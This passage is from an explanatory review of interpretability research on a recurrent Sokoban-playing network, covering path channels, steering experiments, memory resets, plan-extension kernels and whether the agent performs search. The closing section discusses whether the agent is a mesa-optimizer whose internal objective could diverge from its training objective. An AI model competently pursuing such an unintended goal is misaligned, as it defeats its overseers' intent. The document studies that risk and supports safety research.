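Taufeeque and colleagues think the agent-movement channels scored low because they affect the move only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included both pushing and walking steps. This agrees with the hand-built levels, but it can't mean that box channels control only the pushing steps and agent channels only the walking steps. The two scores add up to 139.5%, so if they come from the same steps, either edit alone would have worked on at least 39.5% of them. Editing both groups together scores only 1.8 points higher than editing the box-movement channels alone, which is less than the uncertainty in either score. Scoring the pushing and walking steps separately would show whether the explanation is right.

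The best-case score of 53.2% is also weak evidence of control unless random edits of the same size do clearly worse. If an edit only disrupted the network, so that it picked one of the four moves at random, each attempt would produce the intended move a quarter of the time, and at least one of three attempts would succeed in 1 − 0.75³ ≈ 58% of cases. The box-movement, GNA and PNA scores are far above 58%, so this problem doesn't affect them.

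To steer a whole route instead of a single move, Taufeeque and colleagues built a level in which a box can reach its target by a path of 13 squares or one of 7, and they wrote most of both paths into the starting hidden state. When each path lacked its last two squares, the network completed both, then kept the longer one and dropped the shorter. When the long path lacked three squares and the short one two, the network kept the short path. The network normally chooses short routes, and one missing square changed the outcome, so the result is hard to explain as general disturbance. This is only one level, but it suggests that the network's choice depends on how soon and how strongly a path connects, not on its total length.

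### Are channels better handles than probes?

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes found a predictive rather than causal representation of the plan. They think part of every probe edit is wasted on channels that only correlate with the plan.

In the earlier example, channels a and b both follow a planned push, but the rest of the network reads only a. The probe averages the two channels, so the smallest edit that raises the average by 1 adds 1 to each and has length √2. The change to b is wasted. An edit of the same length to a alone would raise a by about 1.41 instead of 1. If a probe spread its weight evenly over eight channels and the network read only one, a direct edit would be √8 ≈ 2.8 times as effective for its size. A stronger probe edit could make up for this, but strong edits also make the agent move at random.

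For the agent's moves, the measured rate is 53.2% with the channel edits and 20.7% with the probe edits. Even if some of the 53.2% comes from confusion, the channel edits affect the agent's choice much more often than the probe edits do.

The case is much weaker for boxes. The channels score 86.3 ± 2.1% and the probe 82.5 ± 2.5%. These intervals overlap slightly, but the difference could still be real. If both are 95% intervals from independent samples, the difference is 3.8 ± 3.3 points, which only just excludes zero. With the 2024 paper's best-case score for the box probe, 77.8 ± 0.9%, the gap would be a clearer 8.5 points. But the channel and probe edits also differ in form, and perhaps in size, so a gap of a few points could come from how the researchers made the edits.

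A probe that can redirect the agent in about four cases out of five is causal in any ordinary sense, and the 2024 paper calls its box probe strongly causal. The evidence supports the narrower claim that for boxes, single channels are much simpler than the probe and work at least as well, and for the agent, they work considerably better. The simplicity matters because the network's own kernels read and write channels, and researchers can follow them through the weights.

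### Resetting the channels' memory

Steering shows that the network responds to marks in the path channels, but not how much it depends on them to store a plan. To measure that dependence, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the older contents of some channels while the agent played medium-difficulty levels.

To remove the memory in chosen channels, the researchers ran a fresh copy of the network at each step, with an empty state, on the previous observation alone. They then copied those channels from its hidden state into the real network. The channels therefore kept whatever the network could compute from a single observation and lost all older information. Filling them with zeros would also have removed anything they had just computed.

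| Channels reset | Drop in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6 ± 2.8% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3 ± 2.4% |
| All 37 non-path channels | 10.5 ± 1.9% |

These are relative drops. If the network normally solves 76.6% of such levels, it would still solve about 32%, 45% and 69% of them.

The second and third rows are the fairest comparison because the same number of channels was reset in each. Erasing the memory of 37 path channels reduces performance about four times as much as erasing the memory of the 37 others. The hand sorting therefore identified channels that matter for memory, even though the regression on future moves only weakly supported some of the labels.

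After losing the memory of every path channel, the network still solves over 40% of the levels it normally does. It may not need a second plan stored elsewhere to do this. The copied state already contains three ticks of planning, and the real network adds three more before it moves, which may be enough for levels with short routes. The 37 non-path channels also keep their full history, so they may preserve some of the information lost from the path channels.

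The 10.5% drop is the best evidence that the non-path channels also hold some useful memory. The eight GNA and PNA channels are unlikely to be responsible, because the network recomputes the next move at each step. Most of the eight entity channels mark things that are visible on the board, so resetting them should also have little effect. The drop therefore most likely comes from the 21 unlabelled channels, which fits the suspicion that some of them carry part of the plan. Resetting only those 21 would test this.

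### Replacing gates and states with their averages

The ablations that led Taufeeque and colleagues to concentrate on the hidden state replace a whole component with its average, rather than with a plausible recent state. They do this in all three layers at the first tick of each step.

| Component | Drop in performance | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Forget gate f | 2.7% | The amount of old cell state kept at the first tick rarely has to vary |
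| Cell state c | 21.3% | Some levels need information that only the cell state carries over |
| Gates i, j and o, each in turn | 100% | The network cannot do without normal values at the first tick |
| Hidden state h | 100% | The same, for the state that carries most information between steps |

The first two results justify the simplified equation that treats the old cell state as a constant. Performance still falls by a fifth, so the simplification describes most but not all of the network's play. The researchers note that the cell state c looks very similar to the hidden state h, so much of the information that averaging removes from c may survive in h.

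The drops of 100% show that the network needs i, j, o and h, but not whether it fails because it lost its plan or because it broke down more generally. If averaging h only deleted the stored plan, the network should still solve the easiest levels, as it does when the researchers reset all 59 path channels, but it solves none. The averages probably put the network in a state that never occurs in normal play, and two further ticks are not enough to recover. The reset can distinguish the loss of a plan from a general breakdown because it inserts values that the network itself produced from a real board.

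Bush and colleagues steered their agent through its cell state, which also seems at odds with the cell state's small role in FAR.AI's network, but the two results can both be right. Replacing the cell state with its average removes its ordinary variation, while an added probe vector can be much larger than that variation and is added again at every step. The networks may also differ in how much they store in the cell state. Running the same edit on the cell state (c) and the hidden state (h) in both networks would show which explanation is correct.

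## How a planned path grows over ticks and steps

When Bush and colleagues marked only the first move of a long route, their network filled in the rest. A network has to do something similar at the start of every level, when its memory holds no plan yet. Researchers have watched plans form by decoding them after each tick. In FAR.AI's network, they have also found the kernels that extend a path from square to square.

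### Plan accuracy over extra ticks

Bush and colleagues held their agent still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 episodes, so the network completed 15 ticks before its first move. After every tick, they used their 1×1 probes to decode a plan from the last layer's cell state and compared it with what the agent later did. Macro F1 rose over the 15 ticks for the agent's moves and the box pushes. It also rose in the other two layers.

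FAR.AI's network behaves the same way. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found that the box probe's F1 rises over the thinking steps and also between the three ticks of a single step. The plan also gets longer. They measured its length by adding up the unbroken chains of predicted pushes that start at boxes.

F1 measures how well the plan matches the agent's later behaviour, so a network that quickly formed a bad plan and followed it would score well. The rising score shows that the plan converges. The network also solves more levels after thinking steps, which is evidence that the plan improves.

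Another test links the extra time more directly to path length. Bush and colleagues used levels with the same trap as the Cutoff levels, where pushing the nearest box straight onto its target blocks a corridor. They made 80 levels for each of four corridor lengths by rotating and reflecting a few designs, then counted the thinking steps the agent needed to solve at least half of the levels at each length.

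| Corridor length in squares | Thinking steps needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 14 | 3 |

The paper's text gives the second length as 4, but the set contains corridors of length 6. Each additional thinking step corresponds to four more squares of corridor. In the levels with the longest corridors, the decoded path spread backwards from the far end during the thinking steps. When it reached the entrance, the plan for the nearest box changed, and the agent pushed that box out of the way. The regular relation between thinking steps and corridor length is better evidence of a growing path than the F1 curves, because a general benefit from extra time would not produce it.

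Bush and colleagues saved copies of the network early in training. The copies whose plans the probes decoded best also improved most when given five thinking steps. This is weaker evidence, because many abilities improve together during training.

### Walking in circles to gain time

FAR.AI's agent sometimes gets extra ticks in ordinary play by walking in a circle back to its starting square without touching a box. It loses 0.1 points for each step. Taufeeque and colleagues call this *pacing*. They recorded 13,702 such cycles on the medium validation levels, most of which began in the first five steps. They suspected that training favours pacing because it gives the plan time to develop before the agent makes a push it cannot undo.

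To test this on the hard levels, they paired each step in a cycle with a step at the same point of a random episode in which the agent was not pacing.

| | In cycles | Outside cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Box probe's F1 at the start | 51.13 ± 1.52% | 68.13 ± 1.45% |
| Gain in F1 per step | 0.96 ± 0.15 points | 0.60 ± 0.15 points |
| Growth of the plan per step | 2.03 squares | 1.37 squares |

On the medium levels, F1 rose by 1.40 points per step in cycles and 0.84 outside them.

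The low F1 at the start of cycles supports the idea that the agent paces when its plan is poor. The faster improvement is harder to interpret, because a poor plan has more room to improve. On the hard levels, 0.96 points is about 2.0% of the gap between 51.13% and a perfect score, and 0.60 points is about 1.9% of the gap between 68.13% and a perfect score. By this rough measure, the plan improves at almost the same relative rate whether or not the agent is pacing. This is expected, since the network runs the same nine layer updates at every step.

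The comparison of plan length is also biased because the agent pushes boxes outside cycles, and each completed push removes a mark from the plan. This could explain part of the difference of 0.66 squares. For it to explain the whole difference, the agent would have to push a box on about two thirds of the steps outside cycles, which seems too many so early in a level.

Experiments that replace pacing with thinking steps are more convincing. Six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the cycles that began in the first five steps. Taufeeque and colleagues also stopped the agent just as it was about to begin a cycle of N steps and gave it N thinking steps instead. In at least 60% of levels, at least its next 30 steps matched those it had taken after the real cycle. In their blog post, they report that 82.39% of cycles disappeared when the network received the thinking steps first.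 So most cycles seem to matter for the time they take, not for where the agent walks.

The agent also wastes fewer moves after thinking. With six thinking steps, it solved 19.0% of levels with a higher total reward than without them, and 5.3% with a lower one. When the agent solves a level both times, any difference in reward comes only from the number of steps.

In another experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues trained new networks that could also choose to stand still. The penalty for a move was always 0.1, while the penalty for standing still was between 0.05 and 0.1, depending on the network. The agent stood still more often when the penalty for doing so was smaller, but the total number of steps in cycles, including those spent standing still, stayed roughly constant or fell slightly. Standing still therefore replaced walking in cycles, as expected if the agent needs a certain amount of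 time. The networks were not equally good, solving between 60% and 70% of levels.

It is less clear how the network starts to pace. A probe for detecting cycles reached an F1 of 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for always answering yes, so the network may have no explicit signal for pacing. Perhaps the agent wanders when no route has grown far enough to determine its next move, because the ordinary game has no action for standing still. Some cycles are probably accidental. When a level has become unsolvable, the agent circles until time runs out.

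### Where a path begins

The first marks come from the encoder. The encoder and the step from it to a gate's weighted sum are both linear, so Taufeeque and colleagues could combine the two encoder kernels and the gate's 3×3 kernel into one filter that maps the coloured board directly to the gate. Two 4×4 kernels in sequence cover 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 squares in height and width, and the 3×3 kernel extends this to 7 + 3 − 1 = 9.

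In these 9×9 filters, green weights respond to the agent, brown weights to boxes and red weights to targets. The filters for layer 0's box-movement channels activate squares ahead of a box or the agent in the channel's direction, and squares behind a target. For example, a box-right channel first activates to the right of boxes and to the left of targets. Some filters do only part of this; the output-gate filter of L0H17, a box-right channel, starts paths only at the agent and the boxes.

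Since the encoded board enters every layer at every tick, the network keeps renewing these marks and doesn't have to preserve them in memory.

Bush and colleagues had already seen paths grow from both ends in their own network. In one level, arrows spread from the bottom-right box until they joined others that had spread back from the top-right target. In another, arrows spread from two targets during the same tick. The researchers built these levels to make the growth easy to see, so the examples don't show how common each pattern is.

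Bush and colleagues also removed the agent from the board, and the network still formed routes between boxes and targets. This makes sense if their network has similar filters, because boxes and targets are enough to start a route. But in some of these levels the network later lost the finished plan, and they could not explain why.

### Straight extension and turns

The plan-extension kernels in the recurrent layers then extend the first marks. Taufeeque and colleagues divide them into two types. *Linear* kernels continue a path in the same direction, either within one channel or between channels for that direction. *Turn* kernels connect a channel for one direction to a channel for another.

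A "right" mark at row r, column c (with rows counted from the top) means the box leaves that square to the right, so on its next push it will be at column c + 1. If it was moving right before, it came from column c − 1. The table shows what each kernel adds, after correcting for any offset between the channels.

| Kernel | New mark | Square | What the box does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, forward | right | (r, c + 1) | Keeps going right |
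| Linear, backward | right | (r, c − 1) | Was already going right |
| Turn, forward | up | (r, c + 1) | Goes up after this push |
| Turn, backward | up | (r + 1, c) | Went up before this push |

One kernel can handle both the forward and backward turns. For example, a kernel from "right" to "up" can write to the square on the right and the square below at once.

The linear kernels have larger weights than the turn kernels, so a path normally continues straight, and a turn becomes the strongest continuation only when something stops it. This fits the game, where changing a box's direction usually takes a detour. To push a box right and then up, the agent has to walk from the box's left side to the square below it.

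A convolution applies the same kernel to every square, so the network can extend every path on the board at once. Extending eight segments, one from each of four boxes and four targets, takes no longer than extending one.

### Where the extension stops

An extension kernel would continue a path indefinitely if nothing opposed it. A "right" mark on a target, for instance, would mean that the box should be pushed off the target. The encoder and entity channels stop the extension by adding negative input to the path channels at targets, at walls and next to boxes.

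Taufeeque and colleagues illustrate this with the output gate of L1H13, a box-right channel, once the path is complete. The extension kernels that read L0H17 spill over at both the box end and the target end of the path. Negative contributions from the encoder and the target channels of layer 0 cancel the excess there.

The stop works by adding and subtracting, so a strong enough path could presumably override it. This might help when a box has to cross one target to reach another, but the example doesn't include that case.

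### A path in one row

A small calculation with invented weights illustrates how these parts work together. The agent is on square 0, a box is on square 1, and the target is on square 7 of the same row. The finished plan should have "right" on squares 1 to 6.

Let one kernel combine forward and backward extension:

$$
K = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 0 & 0.8 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}
$$

At each update, a square receives 0.8 times the mark on its left, 0.8 times the mark on its right, and an input e from the encoder. Negative results become 0, and results above 1 become 1:

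$$
h_{\text{new}}(x) = \min\bigl(1,\ \max\bigl(0,\ e(x) + 0.8\,h(x-1) + 0.8\,h(x+1)\bigr)\bigr)
$$

All marks start at 0. The encoder adds 1 at the box and on the square before the target, and subtracts 1 on the target and on squares behind the box.

| Square | 0 (agent) | 1 (box) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder input | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
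| After update 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After update 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| After update 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| After update 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each update is one convolution and moves the ends of the path by one square. The two segments meet at the third update. At the fourth, the squares in the middle receive support from both sides, and the whole path reaches full strength. The target stays at 0 because −1 + 0.8 is negative. Without the −1 input, the target would be at 0.8 from the second update onwards.

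The path forms in fewer updates when it starts from both ends. With only the box's input and the forward weight, the mark would first reach square 6 at the sixth update, with a strength of 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

The 3×3 kernels in FAR.AI's network also move a mark by at most one square per layer update, which allows up to nine squares per step. Measured growth was much slower, averaging only about two squares per step even in cycles on the hard levels. One possible reason is that a new mark starts weak and has to build up before it can extend the path. Parts of the plan may also be complete before a cycle begins.

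### Two routes to the same target

The paper's main example has a box above and to the left of its target, with two equally good routes. The box can go down and then right, or right and then down. Suppose, for illustration, that the box is at (2, 2), the target is at (6, 6), and walls fill the space between the routes. The paper describes the path's growth using the sum of L1H17 (box down) and L1H13 (box right).

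| Stage | Down, then right | Right, then down |
|---|---|---|
| First marks near the box | down on (2, 2) and (3, 2) | right on (2, 2) and (2, 3) |
| First marks near the target | right on (6, 5) and (6, 4) | down on (5, 6) and (4, 6) |
| Added by forward extension | down on (4, 2) and (5, 2) | right on (2, 4) and (2, 5) |
| Added by backward extension | right on (6, 3) and (6, 2) | down on (3, 6) and (2, 6) |

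The segments of the first route meet at the corner, where the box arrives at (6, 2) from above and leaves to the right. The turn kernels now make "down" on (5, 2) and "right" on (6, 2) strengthen each other.

If the backward segment has not arrived yet, the forward segment can start the turn alone. If, for example, the linear weight is 0.8 and the turn weight is 0.3, a "down" mark of 1 on (5, 2) adds 0.8 to "down" and 0.3 to "right" on (6, 2). In open space, "down" would be stronger. With a wall below the corner, negative input can remove "down", leaving "right" at 0.3 for the linear kernels to extend.

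In the researchers' level, marks produced by the encoder already show both routes at step 0, tick 1 (the second tick of the first step, since the paper counts both from zero). "Down" and "right" have similar strength on the box's square. The kernels extend the segments over the next six ticks, and by step 2, tick 1, the segments have met. During this time, at step 1, tick 2, "down" wins out over "right" on the box's square, and the network begins to drop the other route.

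By the time the route is complete, the agent has already made two moves. This does no harm if the agent is still walking towards the box. But if it starts beside a box that it could push into a bad position, those two moves may determine whether it can solve the level, so pacing or thinking steps should help most in this case.

### Removing moves that the agent has made

A plan also has to shrink as the agent carries it out. The encoder cancels a used mark when the next observation arrives, but the extension kernels could write it back, so cancelling it once would not be enough. For example, if the agent has just pushed a box from (3, 3) to (3, 4) and will push it right again, the new "right" mark on (3, 4) sends activity backwards to (3, 3), where the network has just removed the old mark.

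Taufeeque and colleagues found that the encoder's filters for path channels often respond to the agent, boxes and targets with the opposite sign to the plan. In the L1H13 example, the filters subtract activity on the agent's square and on the square to the left of the box. After a push to the right, the agent is on the square to the left of the box, so the input that stops the path from growing backwards past the box also removes the push the agent has just made from the plan. This input moves with the agent and the box.

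In the one-row illustration, one push puts the agent on square 1 and the box on square 2, so the encoder now subtracts 1 on square 1 and adds 1 on square 2. At the next update, square 1 receives −1 + 0.8 = −0.2, which becomes 0, while squares 2 to 6 keep their marks.

During thinking steps, the observation stays the same and the agent doesn't move, so the plan can grow without losing completed moves. Thinking steps therefore give a cleaner measure of growth than ordinary play.

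### Average kernels and individual kernels

Taufeeque and colleagues found a clear pattern of one strong weight ahead or behind by averaging the kernels that connect box-movement channels. They also show the individual kernels that connect box-down channels to each other, and report that many have the expected pattern but most do not. Layers 0 and 1 each have three box-down channels, and every connection needs a kernel for each of the four gates, so there are 36 kernels from layer 0 to layer 1 alone.

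Averaging is reasonable if the source channels carry the same marks. Let s be a mark that all of them share, and let K_m be the kernel that reads channel m into one gate. Their combined contribution is

$$
\sum_m K_m * s = \Bigl(\sum_m K_m\Bigr) * s
$$

Only the sum of the kernels then matters, so a single kernel can be irregular even when the sum is regular. The average has the same shape as the sum.

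However, among the box-down channels, L0H14 marks distant pushes and L0H2 marks near ones, so reading them may require different kernels. The gates also multiply each other, so an average over all four can hide what each contributes. The averages therefore describe the kernels' overall tendency well, but they aren't enough to predict exactly how a mark will spread from one channel to another.

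## How blocked and competing paths are dropped, and whether this is search

The extension kernels lengthen every path they can, including paths that end at a wall and competing paths that would send the same box in two directions. The network therefore also has to drop paths. Taufeeque and colleagues describe two mechanisms for this, winner-takes-all and backtracking. Both matter to a dispute about whether the network finds its plan by search, as a chess program finds a move, or in some simpler way.

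### One direction on each square

A winner-takes-all mechanism resolves conflicts on a single square. A box can leave a square in only one direction at a time, so if "down" and "right" are both active on the box's square, the network must drop one. The kernels between short-term box-movement channels subtract each direction from the others on the same square, and each direction strengthens itself, so a small lead grows. The gates j and f sharpen the result because their sigmoid function brings them close to zero when their input is low enough.

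A toy version with invented weights shows the effect. Let a_d be the mark for direction d on the box's square, and let s_d be the weight with which that direction strengthens itself:

$$
a_d^{\text{new}} = \min\Bigl(1,\ \max\bigl(0,\ s_d\,a_d - 0.5 \sum_{d' \neq d} a_{d'}\bigr)\Bigr)
$$

Suppose s is 1.6 for "down" and 1.5 for "right", and both marks start at 0.5.

| Update | Down | Right |
|---|---|---|
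| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |

Without the subtraction, both marks would reach 1 at the second update and stay there. In the real network, "down" also strengthens itself more than "right" does, and the researchers think this difference breaks ties. In the toy version, the difference decides only close cases. For example, "right" wins if it starts at 0.6.

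Taufeeque and colleagues tested the mechanism on a level with two equally good routes, where "down" normally wins on the box's square. When they set the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

Those kernels also carry the turns between the two directions, so the researchers removed more than the suppression. But losing the turns should only make a route harder to complete, so it can't easily explain why a route survives when it would otherwise vanish. The result is still good evidence for suppression, though it comes from one level built to produce a tie. Zeroing only the weights that act within a single square would be a cleaner test.

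Competition on the box's square doesn't by itself remove the rest of the losing route. If the box is at (2, 2) and the target at (6, 6), the route that goes right and then down also has marks on seven other squares, where no other direction competes with them. The extension kernels probably clear those marks. They carry negative as well as positive activity along a path, so once "right" turns negative on the box's square, the forward kernel can pass that negative activity towards the target.

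### Backtracking from a wall

Negative activity can also travel from the far end of a path to where the path went wrong. Taufeeque and colleagues call this backtracking and illustrate it with a 20×20 level in which a path grows backwards from the target, against the direction of the pushes, so "down" marks spread up the board and "right" marks spread to the left. They label three squares D1, D2 and D3.

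1. At D1, the path can continue up or turn left. The linear kernels are stronger than the turn kernels, so "down" wins and the path continues up.
2. At D2, the path meets a wall and turns. It continues as "right" marks in L2H9, a long-term box-right channel.
3. At D3, the path meets another wall. The output gate of L2H9 is strongly negative on wall squares, and the channel becomes negative there.
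4. The negative activity spreads from D3 back towards D2, and "down" weakens at D1.
5. "Right" becomes active at D1, and a new branch grows from there until it meets the path coming from the box.

The forward kernel of L2H9 carries out the fourth stage. The network built this path backwards, so the forward kernel leads back to where the path began. The researchers show the path at D3 at step 5, tick 1, and the correct route at step 9, tick 1, so the correction took at most 12 ticks.

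Suppose the extension weight is 0.8, as in the earlier one-row illustration, and the last free square has a mark of 0.6 on one side and a wall at −1 on the other. The square receives 0.8 × (0.6 − 1) = −0.32. The retreat starts here, because the square is now negative and weakens the square before it at the next update.

Taufeeque and colleagues don't trace every link. The negative activity starts in a box-right channel, but the marks between D2 and D1 are in box-down channels. Presumably the turn kernels carry the activity from the box-right channel to the box-down channels.

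To test this account, they replaced the negative values on the wall squares near D3 with their absolute values. The path did not retreat, and the network tried to join the two halves of the route straight through the wall. This shows that the sign of the activity at the wall matters a great deal. The test is weaker evidence about what the negative values do in normal play, because a positive value on a wall square falsely marks the route as continuing there. Setting the values to zero would have removed the negative activity without adding a false mark.

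The researchers then ran a larger version of the test on 512 levels. They looked for moments when a planned square's activity fell by more than half in one step, after a neighbouring square's activity had become negative. They made the neighbour's activity positive and counted a success if the planned square no longer weakened.

| Channels | Success, with 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Long-term | 85.1 ± 5.0% |
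| Short-term | 48.9 ± 3.3% |

Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the gap to other uses of negative activity in short-term channels. This activity also plays a part in winner-takes-all and in rules of thumb that keep boxes out of deadlocks, so a mark can fall for reasons unrelated to a blocked path. They expect filtering out such cases would raise the 48.9%, but did not report a filtered figure.

The explanation is plausible, but another likely cause is that the encoder deletes short-term marks as the agent carries out its moves. A deleted mark also loses more than half its activity, and making a neighbour positive would not necessarily prevent that. Still, backtracking remains unconfirmed in about half of the short-term cases. If the intervals are ordinary binomial intervals, they correspond to roughly 195 long-term and 880 short-term cases, so the test succeeded in only about 55% of all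 cases.

The 512-level test also has the same weakness as the single-level test, because a positive neighbour supports the planned square through the extension kernels regardless of what caused the original fall. In channels such as L1H17, which mark planned moves with negative numbers, taking an absolute value would erase a mark instead of restoring one.

### Reading the strength of a mark as a value

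In reinforcement learning, a *value function* estimates how much reward will follow from a position. The network is designed to compute this estimate in its output network. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the path channels act like a second value function, in which the strength of a mark shows how good the network's plan is at that square. Strong marks override weak ones, and the extension kernels spread both support and opposition along a path. No single number gives the value of a whole route. Instead, they describe a plan's effective value as an equilibrium among its marks.

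The level where the network kept a 13-square route instead of a 7-square one is a good test of this reading. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the choice to the linear kernels, which gave the longer route higher activation when it reached the target.

The training reward favours the short route because six extra pushes add at least 0.6 points in step penalties. Training also discounted future reward by a factor of 0.97 per step, so a reward six steps later is worth about 17% less (0.97⁶ ≈ 0.83). If a mark estimated future reward, it would reflect this difference, but the outcome depended on which route connected more strongly.

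Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network favours the valid plan closest to completion. In ordinary play this is usually the shorter route, because paths grow by one square per update and a shorter route tends to connect first. The network can therefore favour short routes without storing their lengths. The conclusion rests on one level and on a starting state that the researchers wrote in by hand, which training would have had little opportunity to correct.

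The reward estimate seems to depend on the number of squares in the plan. The network therefore has information about the length of its plan, but apparently doesn't use it to choose between routes.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues trained value probes on single squares and found no separate value for each plan. This is only weak evidence that plan values are absent, because every square in a position had the same training label, the reward estimate for the whole position. Training therefore taught the probes to ignore differences between squares, and any plan values could have shown up only in the probes' errors.

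"Value" therefore describes the path channels only loosely. Their marks influence which route survives, as a value would, but they measure how well the rest of the path supports a move more than how much reward the move will bring. The same mark also both records a move and scores it, so a route with a poor score fades from the short-term channels and the network would have to rebuild it, whereas a search program can store a complete route with a poor score and return to it later.

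A stricter test would use two routes of equal length and shape, one of which traps another box. If the marks on that route were weaker than those on the other before the network settled on either, they would carry some information about consequences.

### Two accounts of search

Bush and colleagues describe their network's method as parallel bidirectional search. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence, even if it has no explicit model of the world. Their probes give evidence that the network forms plans, and their steering experiments give evidence that those plans influence its actions.

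Bush and colleagues' evidence that the agent evaluates plans is mostly a set of examples, which they present as qualitative. In one, the decoded plan starts with a short route that turns out to be blocked, then changes to a longer one. In another, the network changes which target it assigns to a box. In others, the plan adapts when walls appear or disappear during a level. They interpret these examples as showing that the agent judges a plan and improves it.

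Winner-takes-all and backtracking could produce such revisions in FAR.AI's network, and perhaps in theirs. Whether this counts as evaluation depends partly on how evaluation is defined. A wall weakens a path that runs into it, and the weakness spreads until another path wins; no separate stage checks a finished plan. The corridor levels are harder to describe this way, because the plan for the near box changed when the far box's path reached the corridor entrance. The network's planning must therefore depend to some extent on how one box's route affects another's.

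FAR.AI's researchers have changed their position more than once. In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues define a search algorithm as one that considers many plans, evaluates them by their predicted outcomes and picks the best. In the October 2024 version, they thought the agent's behaviour strongly suggested search, although they could not rule out elaborate rules of thumb. Their probes gave very little support for search, because the researchers found no two plans represented at once and nothing that would choose between plans. In a 2025 revision, they reported with low confidence that the network does no explicit search.

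The channel work removes one of those reasons for doubt. A box probe assigns each square a single label, so it can't show both "down" and "right" on the box's square. The channels show both, each at the start of a complete route, as well as a mechanism that picks one. The other reason, the lack of a separate value for each plan, remains.

The first version of the channel paper was titled *Interpreting learned search* and endorsed Bush and colleagues' description. The later version, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, drops the word "search" from its title and describes a planning-like algorithm. Taufeeque and colleagues also retreat from the search claim in their conference slides, where they conclude that the network has "sort of a value function".

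An appendix to the first version lists four components of a search algorithm and compares them in a table with A*, a standard search method. A* keeps a list of positions and always expands the one with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance left.

| Component | A* | DRC network |
|---|---|---|
| State | One complete board position | Marks on separate squares, with no unified state |
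| Transition model | The positions that legal moves lead to | Extension kernels, with negative input at obstacles |
| What to expand next | The position with the lowest sum | All paths at once, mostly in straight lines |
| Final choice | The shortest complete plan | The strongest direction on each square |

The difference in the first row is large. Four boxes and an agent can be arranged in about 38 million ways on an empty 8×8 area, while one set of direction marks has only 4 × 64 = 256 entries. Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge that the network treats each box separately, and that each layer has its own version of the plan and its own marks of strength.

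The third row is also incomplete. The network tends to extend paths towards boxes and targets, but only when the box and the target are no more than about 10 to 15 squares apart. The researchers suspect that some of the unlabelled channels, which they call heuristics, provide this guidance, but they have not worked out how.

A comparison with an A* solver supports the same conclusion. Taufeeque and colleagues solved the levels with A*, estimating the remaining distance as the sum of each box's distance to its nearest target. The number of positions A* expanded had little relation to the number of thinking steps the network needed, but levels that needed more thinking steps tended to have longer optimal solutions. A path-growing method should produce this pattern. A* examines positions one at a time, so it slows down when boxes can move in many different orders, while the network extends all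 its paths together and mainly needs time for them to connect.

More thinking time also doesn't always improve the solution. In one medium level, the agent without thinking steps moved one box partway, placed two others and finished the first on its way back. With six thinking steps, it placed the boxes in a less efficient order and had to double back. A search that kept the complete solution with the highest reward would not normally get worse with more time, although a search with a rough scoring rule could.

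The researchers had some evidence, which they consider weak, against a simple rule of thumb based on the part of the board each square receives information from. The ResNet covers a much larger area of the board in a single pass but plays worse, and the DRC's pool-and-inject route lets information cross the board quickly.

It is reasonable to say that the network searches for a route for one box, because it extends alternatives from both ends, abandons some that are blocked and commits to one that connects. There is much less evidence that it searches over solutions to a whole level. Nobody has shown that it represents two complete solutions for all four boxes, compares them and chooses the better one. Much of the disagreement comes from not specifying which of these kinds of search is meant.

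### The claim to have found a mesa-optimizer

The dispute matters for AI safety because it bears on whether the agent is a *mesa-optimizer*. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) introduced the term. It calls a system an optimizer if the system searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective that the system explicitly represents. A mesa-optimizer is an optimizer produced by another optimizer, such as a training process. The worry is that its internal objective could differ from the training objective, so that it competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations.

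Taufeeque and colleagues claim that their network settles whether agents of this kind exist. They cite its internal planning process and the path-channel strengths, which they treat as a learned value function. They also cite a harmless difference between the inner and outer goals, since training penalizes every step but the marks ignore path length. Earlier, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues had argued that transformers, the networks behind language models, can perform a form of linear regression on the examples in their input and so optimize a goal internally. Taufeeque and colleagues consider this hardly agentic. Sokoban is a better example because the network chooses actions that change its surroundings.

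How strongly one can claim that the network is a mesa-optimizer depends on the definition. In their slides, Taufeeque and colleagues define a mesa-optimizer as an AI that optimizes a goal and was itself produced by an optimizer, while the channel paper refers to pursuing goals through internal reasoning. The network fits both descriptions fairly well, because it forms routes to targets, abandons some that fail, and acts on the result.

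The network fits the 2019 definition less well because that definition requires an explicit objective. The network represents where the targets are, but it favors them because the encoder's filters start paths there, and it favors short routes because the extension kernels connect them sooner. Nobody has identified a score for whole-level plans that the network uses to choose between them. The nearest candidate is the reward estimate, but the 13-square route suggests that the network doesn't use it to make that choice.

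For the same reason, the difference between the inner and outer goals can be interpreted in two ways. The network may have an objective that leaves out path length, or it may have no separate objective, only a procedure that usually finds short routes and goes wrong in a state that never occurred in training. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities. Researchers could hope to find and correct a separate objective, but if there is only a procedure, they would have to predict its behaviour case by case.

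The range of goals is also very narrow. In every training level, the agent must push four boxes onto four targets, which are marked in the observation, so the network has little opportunity to learn a different goal that would still earn a high reward. The network can serve as evidence that training without a built-in model can produce an internal planning process, but it provides little evidence about how often such a process would pursue an unintended goal in a system with more varied tasks.

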